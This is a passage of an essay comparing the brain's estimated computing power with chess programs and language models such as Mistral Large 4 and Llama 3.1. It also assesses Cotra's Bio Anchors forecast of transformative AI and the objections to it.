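The general idea is reasonable, because brains did not evolve to play chess. Moravec points out that they are far worse at some other unnatural tasks. He estimates that a person following a computer's instructions by hand carries out less than one per second, or under a millionth of a MIPS. By his figures, that is less than one part in 10^14 of the brain's computing power. A brain could therefore be much more powerful than Deep Blue and still only match it at chess.

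But this provides very little support for Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power. He had no independent measurement of Kasparov's efficiency, and only calls 1/30 plausible. If his estimate had been ten times higher, he could have used 1/300 instead.

The figure also depends on which program he compared with Kasparov. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Stockfish 8 reached Kasparov's rating at the speed of a 1994 desktop computer. Moravec puts personal computers in 1995 at about 30 MIPS. If we use that as a rough value for the 1994 machine, the computing power needed to match Kasparov falls to about a three-millionth of what Moravec estimates for the brain. Better software therefore lowers the estimate of Kasparov's efficiency by a factor of 100,000, even though his brain had not changed.

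An efficiency of 1/30 could mean at least two things. Perhaps only a small part of the brain is useful for chess, and the rest does other jobs, such as controlling breathing and posture. The part that plays chess might then have no more computing power than Deep Blue, and so no advantage that would let it use a simpler method. Or perhaps a large part of the brain works on the game, using general methods that take 30 operations for each one in a specialised program. Only the second possibility fits the compensation claim, because the brain would be using its extra computing power in place of specialised chess software.

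Nobody knows which is closer to the truth. Brain scans can show which areas become more active when someone studies a chess position, but they can't measure how much of the processing in those areas contributes to choosing a move.

### What remains unknown about human methods

These objections show only that the methods people use to play chess could be simpler than a chess program's. A brain could have both enormous resources and complicated methods, and nothing about Deep Blue rules that out.

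The experiments on players offer a little positive evidence. A simple program can learn chunks in a way that reproduces some features of human memory, and a short model that scores positions and searches ahead predicts some human moves. But the memory model doesn't play chess, and the other model covers a game much simpler than chess and still gets most individual moves wrong. The models' errors may come from random variation between one choice and the next, or from thinking that the models leave out.

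Search also makes it harder to compare programs with brains. A player who plans five moves ahead has to imagine each new position, remember which lines are worth coming back to, and decide when to stop. A program can do this with a few dozen lines of code, because computers easily store and recall exact information. Nobody knows how a network of neurons does it, or how complicated that network has to be.

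Chess players also use abilities that aren't specific to chess. A master can hear the rules of a new variant once and start playing sensibly, and can explain afterwards why a move was a mistake. AlphaZero would need new training for the variant and can't explain anything in words. Even if a simple process of recognition and search is enough for human chess, those other abilities may not be simple.

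### From games to open-ended tasks

The success of simple learning programs has led some people to the opposite conclusion, that general intelligence must be fairly easy. In 2016 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out that DeepMind's Atari program had learned dozens of video games from the pixels on the screen without adjustments for each one. He thought AlphaGo had similarly succeeded because DeepMind found one powerful insight, which let it ignore most of the detailed improvements other developers had made.

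Tomasik agrees that a new general tool can sometimes make many specialised ones obsolete at once. But he thinks AlphaGo succeeded mainly because Go is a simple problem. He also points out that DeepMind's Atari program scored 0% on the game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Later researchers did better by rewarding programs for curiosity. Tomasik thinks most AI progress consists of small adjustments like this one.

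His main argument is that most of these games are unusually convenient. In Go or Space Invaders, everything that matters is visible on a two-dimensional grid, the list of possible actions is short, and exact rules determine what each action does. Poker, another of his examples, hides some of the information but is otherwise similar. In the real world, much of the relevant information is hidden or hard to measure, and the number of possible actions is practically unlimited. His example is printing a string of fewer than 50 letters, which can be done in about 10^84 ways, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

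He concluded that victories in games were weak evidence that general AI would arrive within a decade or two. He thought that a general system would also need common sense and the ability to plan at several levels of detail, and that developers could not get these just by "scaling up deep reinforcement learning or something".

Current AI has made much of this out of date. Language models regularly write text much longer than 50 letters, and the number of possible texts has not been a serious obstacle. A model writes one fragment at a time and, at each step, gives a probability to every fragment in a fixed vocabulary. AlphaGo's network similarly gives a probability to every legal move, which Tomasik saw as a sign of Go's simplicity. Models have also learned a lot of common sense from text, and systems built on them can plan and carry out long programming tasks, using other software when needed.

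Tomasik was right that game-playing methods alone would not be enough. Developers trained these systems on enormous amounts of human writing before using much reinforcement learning. But they are still deep neural networks, and making them larger improved them much more than he expected. His prediction that deep learning would remain a large part of future AI systems has held so far.

His point about exact rules has held up better. A Go program can play millions of games against itself because the rules determine who won. Developers have had similar success with reinforcement learning in mathematics and programming, where software can often check an answer. A business strategy or a piece of advice is much harder to score, because its effects may take years to appear and depend on what other people do.

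Skill at games and at open-ended tasks can also develop separately. Language models can discuss chess, write a chess program and do many unrelated tasks, but they generally play chess worse than specialised programs a tiny fraction of their size. So Tomasik's argument that victories in games were weak evidence for general AI is still good, even though progress on open-ended tasks came faster than he expected.

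## Present AI systems and past forecasts set against the brain's figures

Language models are easier to compare with a brain than chess programs are, because they do many of the tasks educated people do with words, numbers and computers. When a developer publishes a model's size, a short calculation gives the computing power the model uses.

Many comparisons put the brain at 10^15 FLOP/s. In 2020, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith reviewed several ways of estimating this for the foundation Open Philanthropy. He thought it more likely than not that, with the right software, 10^15 FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain, though one of his main methods gave a range of 10^13 to 10^17. A rate of 10^15 FLOP/s allows six or seven operations for each of the brain's 1.5 × 10^14 synaptic events a second.

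### The computing power of a running model

Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, is a useful example because anyone can download its parameters. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, the model has about a trillion parameters and contains 128 specialised sub-networks, known as experts. For each token (a word or part of a word), it uses four of these experts and a shared one. ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk* gives Mistral's figure of 49 billion active parameters per token, while the model's documentation gives about 52 billion.

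Each active parameter accounts for one multiplication and one addition per token, so a token takes about 98 billion operations. In Artificial Analysis' *Mistral*, a comparison of the company's models, the preview version produced about 93 tokens a second. The running compute is therefore

2 × 49 billion × 93 ≈ 9 × 10^12 FLOP/s

or slightly less than a hundredth of Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain. To use 10^15 FLOP/s at that speed, a model would need over 5 trillion active parameters. The formula leaves out the work of relating each token to earlier ones, which becomes substantial when the text is very long.

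The gap is even larger when measured in operations per token. A person speaking 150 words a minute produces about 3.3 tokens a second, so a brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s performs about 3 × 10^14 operations per token, about 3,000 times as many as the model. But the brain also uses some of those operations to control posture, watch the listener and plan the next sentence.

Models can spend extra computation on planning too, by writing out long passages of reasoning before they answer. The released version of Mistral Large 4 took about 20 minutes per task on its high setting in tests by Artificial Analysis. At the preview's speed, it would have performed roughly 10^16 operations per task, not counting those needed to read its input, and a brain would perform as many in 11 seconds.

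Running the model still takes a powerful machine. The examples in its documentation use eight graphics processors, and a single high-end processor introduced in 2022 can perform up to about 10^15 operations a second. One reason for using eight is that the machine has to hold all trillion parameters in memory, even though each token uses only about 5% of them. The same machine can serve many users at once. Brains also use their connections sparsely. If the average neuron fires once a second, only about 1% of neurons fire in the 11 milliseconds the model takes to produce a token.

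Mistral Large 4 can read text and images, and Mistral says it is fluent in more than 160 languages. The company also says the model solved 93% of the exercises in Cybench, a set of computer security problems. It scored 26 on Artificial Analysis's index, which combines nine tests of skills such as programming, physics and office work. The preview version scored 25 on this index and 38 on an earlier edition, so the score depends heavily on which tests are included. Some Chinese open models score higher.

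Mistral Large 4 has no body, and its parameters stay fixed after training. A new employee gets better at a job over months of doing it, but the model can do so only if someone trains it again or gives it notes on what happened before.

The strongest closed models are more capable, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish how many parameters they have. Outsiders can guess the number from a model's speed and price, but speed and price also depend on the hardware and the company's profit margin.

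Mistral Large 4's abilities suggest that a lot of skilled work with language takes far less computing power than the estimate for a whole brain. If about a hundredth of the brain's activity goes into the same kind of work, the brain and the model use similar amounts of computing power for it. This doesn't prove that a hundredth of 10^15 FLOP/s is enough for human-level performance, because there is too much the model can't do.

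### Training compute and a human lifetime

A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s performs about 10^24 operations in its first 32 years. Training an artificial network takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how the parameters should change. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token, on 15.6 trillion tokens. That comes to 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which matches the figure Meta published.

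The table compares several models with the human total. The figures for GPT-4 and Grok 4 are estimates by Epoch AI.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of a 32-year human total |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3.1 × 10^23 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | about 2 × 10^25 | 20 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10^25 | 38 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | about 5 × 10^26 | 500 |

Large language models therefore take much more computation to train than a brain performs while growing up, but much less to run. Developers can do that much computation in training because they use thousands of processors at once. Reading Llama's training text at 93 tokens a second would take about 5,300 years.

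This is relevant to the compensation claim because the learning algorithms behind these models are fairly simple, yet the models have far fewer connections than a brain. The amount of training, rather than the number of parallel units, mostly makes up for the algorithms' simplicity. A simple algorithm can therefore achieve a lot without a brain's resources if it has far more to learn from than a person does.

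### How much each has to learn from

By the generous estimate given earlier, a person takes in fewer than 900 million words by the age of 20. Llama's 15.6 trillion tokens are about 12 trillion words, more than 13,000 times as many. The real difference is probably larger, because few people take in so much language. BabyLM, a competition to train models on realistic amounts of language, limits entrants to 100 million words, about what a child has heard by the age of 13. The best entries have become fairly good at recognising grammatical sentences, but their general abilities are far below a 13-year-old's.

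A brain performs over 200 times as much computation per word as Meta did in training Llama. Dividing the brain's operations over its first 20 years by 900 million words gives about 7 × 10^14 operations per word. Perhaps a brain learns more from each word because it does more with that word, for example by connecting the sentence to what is happening nearby or by remembering it later.

Developers can't easily get the same benefit by training for longer on the same text. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that repeating a text collection up to four times was almost as good as using new text, but further repetition soon added little. Present training methods can't match human efficiency with data, however much computation they use.

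Yann LeCun, another AI researcher, argues that counting words leaves out most of what children learn from. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and that the roughly two million nerve fibres from the eyes each carry about one byte per second. That comes to about 10^14 bytes, more than the roughly 6 × 10^13 bytes in Llama's training text.

This is a good reason to think sight could help a child learn how objects behave. It explains less well how children learn language and reasoning from so few words, because children born blind also learn to speak and think without this visual data. Much of the data is also repetitive, since a room looks almost the same from one second to the next.

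Evolution could be another hidden source of training, but the human genome holds only about 750 megabytes, roughly 1/80,000 the size of Llama's training text, so it can't pass on an equivalent store of facts. It could still pass on a better way of learning or useful starting connections. If so, people's ability to learn from less data is evidence that the brain's initial design contains something present models lack.

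### Hinton's argument that machines may learn better

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the main developers of modern neural networks, suggested in a 2023 interview with MIT Technology Review that large language models might have a much better learning algorithm than the brain. He pointed out that the brain has about 100 trillion connections, while the models had at most about a trillion. Yet he said GPT-4 knew hundreds of times more than any one person.

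In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated from memory experiments that an adult remembers about a billion bits of information. Spread over 150 trillion synapses, that is one bit per 150,000 synapses. In 2024 Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained language models on facts about invented people and found that they could store about two bits per parameter. By these rough figures, a parameter could hold around 300,000 times as much factual knowledge as a synapse.

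The usual training procedure is very good at fitting a lot of knowledge into a limited number of connections, but people seem to be better at learning from a few examples. Allen-Zhu and Li's models needed to see each fact about a thousand times to store two bits of knowledge per parameter, while a person can often remember a fact after hearing it once.

Hinton has observed that a person lives for only a few billion seconds but has about 10^14 synapses, or tens of thousands for every second of experience. In his description, there is little reason to limit the number of connections in a brain, and a learning algorithm suited to it would extract as much as possible from each experience. Developers have the opposite problem, because text is plentiful and every parameter adds to the cost of running the model.

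In the same interview, Hinton disputed that people are always better at learning from few examples. He said a person should be compared with a model that has already finished its main training, since adults also bring years of experience to a new task. Such a model can often learn a new task from a handful of examples. This is a fair point about new tasks, but it doesn't explain how a child gets to that stage with so much less language than a model.

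Brains also use their synapses for much more than remembering facts. Landauer's estimate covers material such as words, pictures and music, but not skills such as catching a ball or recognising a friend from behind. Most of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, and large parts of the cortex process sight, sound and touch. Robots are still much worse than people at ordinary physical work such as tidying an unfamiliar kitchen. If most synapses serve skills that language models don't have, the number of facts per synapse is a poor measure of how good the brain's learning algorithm is.

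Hinton's other argument is that developers can run many identical copies of a network on different texts, then combine what all of them learned by averaging the changes to their parameters. People can't do this because no two brains have the same connections, so they have to explain things to each other in words, which is much slower. This advantage accounts for much of the difference in how many facts machines and people know. But machines would have it with almost any learning algorithm, so it doesn't show that the algorithm they use is better than the brain's.

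### Cotra's forecast

For decades, people have used brain figures to predict when human-level AI would arrive, and their record is poor. Eliezer Yudkowsky's dialogue *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) opens with Moravec's projection, from his 1988 book *Mind Children*, that it would arrive around 2010. In 2005, supercomputers passed 10^14 calculations a second, Moravec's later estimate of the computing power needed to run a mind. That estimate did not cover training, which has turned out to require a much larger total amount of computation. A machine of that speed would have needed about 12,000 years to train Llama 3.1 405B.

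Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, concentrated on training in a 2020 report known as Bio Anchors. She estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system with the methods of 2020. Then she estimated how quickly better methods, cheaper chips and larger budgets would make that amount affordable. The report uses six biological comparisons, or anchors, three of which involve training a network with roughly the brain's running compute:

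| Anchor | Amount of training it assumes | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What one brain performs while growing up | 5% |
| Neural network (three versions) | What a network of roughly the brain's power would need, for short, medium or long tasks | 65% in total |
| Genome | What a network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes would need | 10% |
| Evolution | What all nervous systems performed since the first neurons | 10% |

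She reserved the remaining 10% for the possibility that all of these were too low.

Longer tasks require more computation for training because a network can't learn from an attempt until it gets feedback. Suppose a network uses 10^16 operations for each second of experience and needs 10^14 attempts to learn. Training takes 10^30 operations if each attempt lasts one second, and 3.6 × 10^33 if each lasts an hour.

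The evolution anchor is far higher than the lifetime anchor. Tiny worms make up most of the total because there are so many of them. If 10^21 worms each perform 10^4 operations a second for a billion years, they perform about 3 × 10^41 operations, more than 10^17 times as many as one person does while growing up. Both anchors rest on estimates of what nervous systems compute, but they differ so much because they make different assumptions about how much of evolution a developer would have to repeat.

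Cotra's combined forecast gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Scott Alexander's summary in *Biological Anchors*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. In 2022 she moved her own median to an earlier date, about 2040.

### Yudkowsky's and Byrnes's objections

Yudkowsky objected that the brain's use of a resource is a very poor guide to how much of it a machine will need. A brain runs on about 20 watts, for example, but nobody would predict that human-level AI would arrive as soon as engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. He thought brains and computers use both energy and computation too differently for such comparisons to be useful. He also expected that new methods would change how much computation was needed before anyone could reach Cotra's figures.

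The energy example is a little unfair, because performance is more closely related to computation than to electricity. Defenders of the report also replied that it didn't assume developers would copy the brain or evolution. They treated its estimates as a rough guide to how much computation would probably be enough, and thought the actual date would depend on other things too.

Present models give Yudkowsky's argument some support. Training Llama 3.1 405B took 38 times as much computation as a brain performs in 32 years, while running Mistral Large 4 takes about a hundredth as much computation as a brain does. So there is no single ratio between the computation used by machines and by brains, even for systems that do similar work with language. But both figures are within a factor of a few hundred of the brain's, much closer than we would expect if the brain's figures were completely irrelevant.

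Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, gives a different reason why a whole-brain estimate could mislead. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he argued that a machine would only need to run the brain's algorithm in a way that suits a computer chip, without reproducing what each neuron does. He concluded that about 10^14 FLOP/s would probably be enough.

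Simulating the electric currents in all of a pocket calculator's transistors as it adds two numbers would take an enormous number of operations, but a computer can add the same numbers with one. Much of a neuron's complicated chemistry could likewise carry out a fairly simple step. A machine could also avoid averaging many noisy signals or learning separate copies of the same edge detector.

Byrnes also thinks that developers could skip most of evolution's search, because they would design the learning algorithm themselves and let the system learn everything else as a person does. If a machine needed only 10^14 FLOP/s and 32 years of experience, training would take 10^23 operations, less than a third of what OpenAI used for GPT-3. Companies would then have had enough computing power for years but would still lack the algorithm.

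This is possible, but nobody has built such a machine. The efficiency of present language models supports Byrnes's view that 10^15 FLOP/s may be more than necessary to run a capable system. Their huge training requirements are not evidence for or against his view, since he expects human-level AI to use a different method. His estimate depends on an algorithm that nobody has yet described in enough detail to test.

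### What went wrong with the 2050s forecast

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Alexander revisits Cotra's report and credits it with predicting the AI boom and recognising how much progress would come from larger networks. He also thinks that its assumptions held up better than those of its critics in most cases. But he considers its central date no longer plausible, because most current forecasts range from the late 2020s to the 2040s. The exceptions come from people who expect present methods to reach a dead end.

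The forecast hasn't failed yet. It gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, so even an early arrival would be compatible with it, and progress may still slow. But we can already check the estimates that went into the forecast.

Cotra assumed that better methods would halve the computation needed every two to three years. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI had found a halving every 16 months for image recognition, but she expected slower progress for a transformative system. A discussion of the report on Astral Codex Ten treats her assumption as the main error and the rest as more or less correct. One participant adds that the forecast would still have been much too late if Cotra had rounded Hernandez and Brown's figure up instead of down.

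A simplified version of the calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose training would have required ten billion times more computation in 2020 than anyone could afford, and that cheaper chips and larger budgets doubled the affordable amount each year. The first results column in the table shows how many years it would take to close the gap. The other two show how many it would take if the brain needed 10 or 100 times less computing power than originally estimated. Because a smaller network also needs fewer training examples, these reductions would cut the computation needed for training by a factor of about 100 or 10,000.

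| Improvement in methods | Original brain estimate | 10 times lower | 100 times lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute needed halves every 2.5 years | 24 years | 19 years | 14 years |
| Compute needed halves every 16 months | 19 years | 15 years | 11 years |
| Compute needed falls sixfold each year | 9 years | 7 years | 6 years |

Using Hernandez and Brown's rate instead of Cotra's saves only about five years, so the participant's remark is plausible. The sixfold rate that Ho and colleagues estimated from recent models saves about 15 years. But other estimates are much lower, such as 1.57-fold a year for small public models. If that were the true rate, Cotra's assumption would have been only moderately too slow, and most of the error would come from elsewhere.

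The brain estimate could explain part of the forecast's error. If the compute used to run Mistral Large 4 turned out to be enough for human-level work, the original figure of 10^15 would have been about 100 times too high. The table's figures suggest that this could account for about ten years of the error at Cotra's rate of progress. No one can confirm this until a system of known size can do everything the forecast covered.

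The weights Cotra gave the anchors may have mattered more. Training present models has taken between 10^25 and 10^27 operations, much closer to the lifetime anchor's 10^24 than to any estimate based on evolution. Cotra gave the lifetime anchor only 5% of the weight. That was reasonable in 2020, because companies could already nearly afford 10^24 operations and machines learned much less efficiently than children. But if transformative AI arrives with only ten or a hundred times more training computation than today, the lifetime anchor, which is the simplest comparison with the brain, will have been the most accurate.

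Some of Alexander's critics think he is too generous for this reason. One argues that estimating how much computation human-level AI needs was the hardest part of the forecast, and that Cotra got it badly wrong. The same critic thinks that including worms in the evolution anchor casts doubt on the whole method, since what individual worms computed had little to do with how humans evolved. Alexander replies that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, so removing them hardly changes the date. That is true, but it doesn't show that the remaining anchors are reliable. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecast much earlier dates, kept Cotra's general framework but replaced the biological anchors with his own estimate.

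Critics also point out that Cotra's report didn't anticipate how much models would gain from reasoning longer before each answer. Developers can now improve results by using more computing power when a model runs, much as Jones's Hex programs could replace training with search. Yudkowsky had predicted that new methods would upset this kind of forecast, so his defenders count this development in his favour. Others think the effect is limited, because extra reasoning eventually costs more than hiring a person to do the work.
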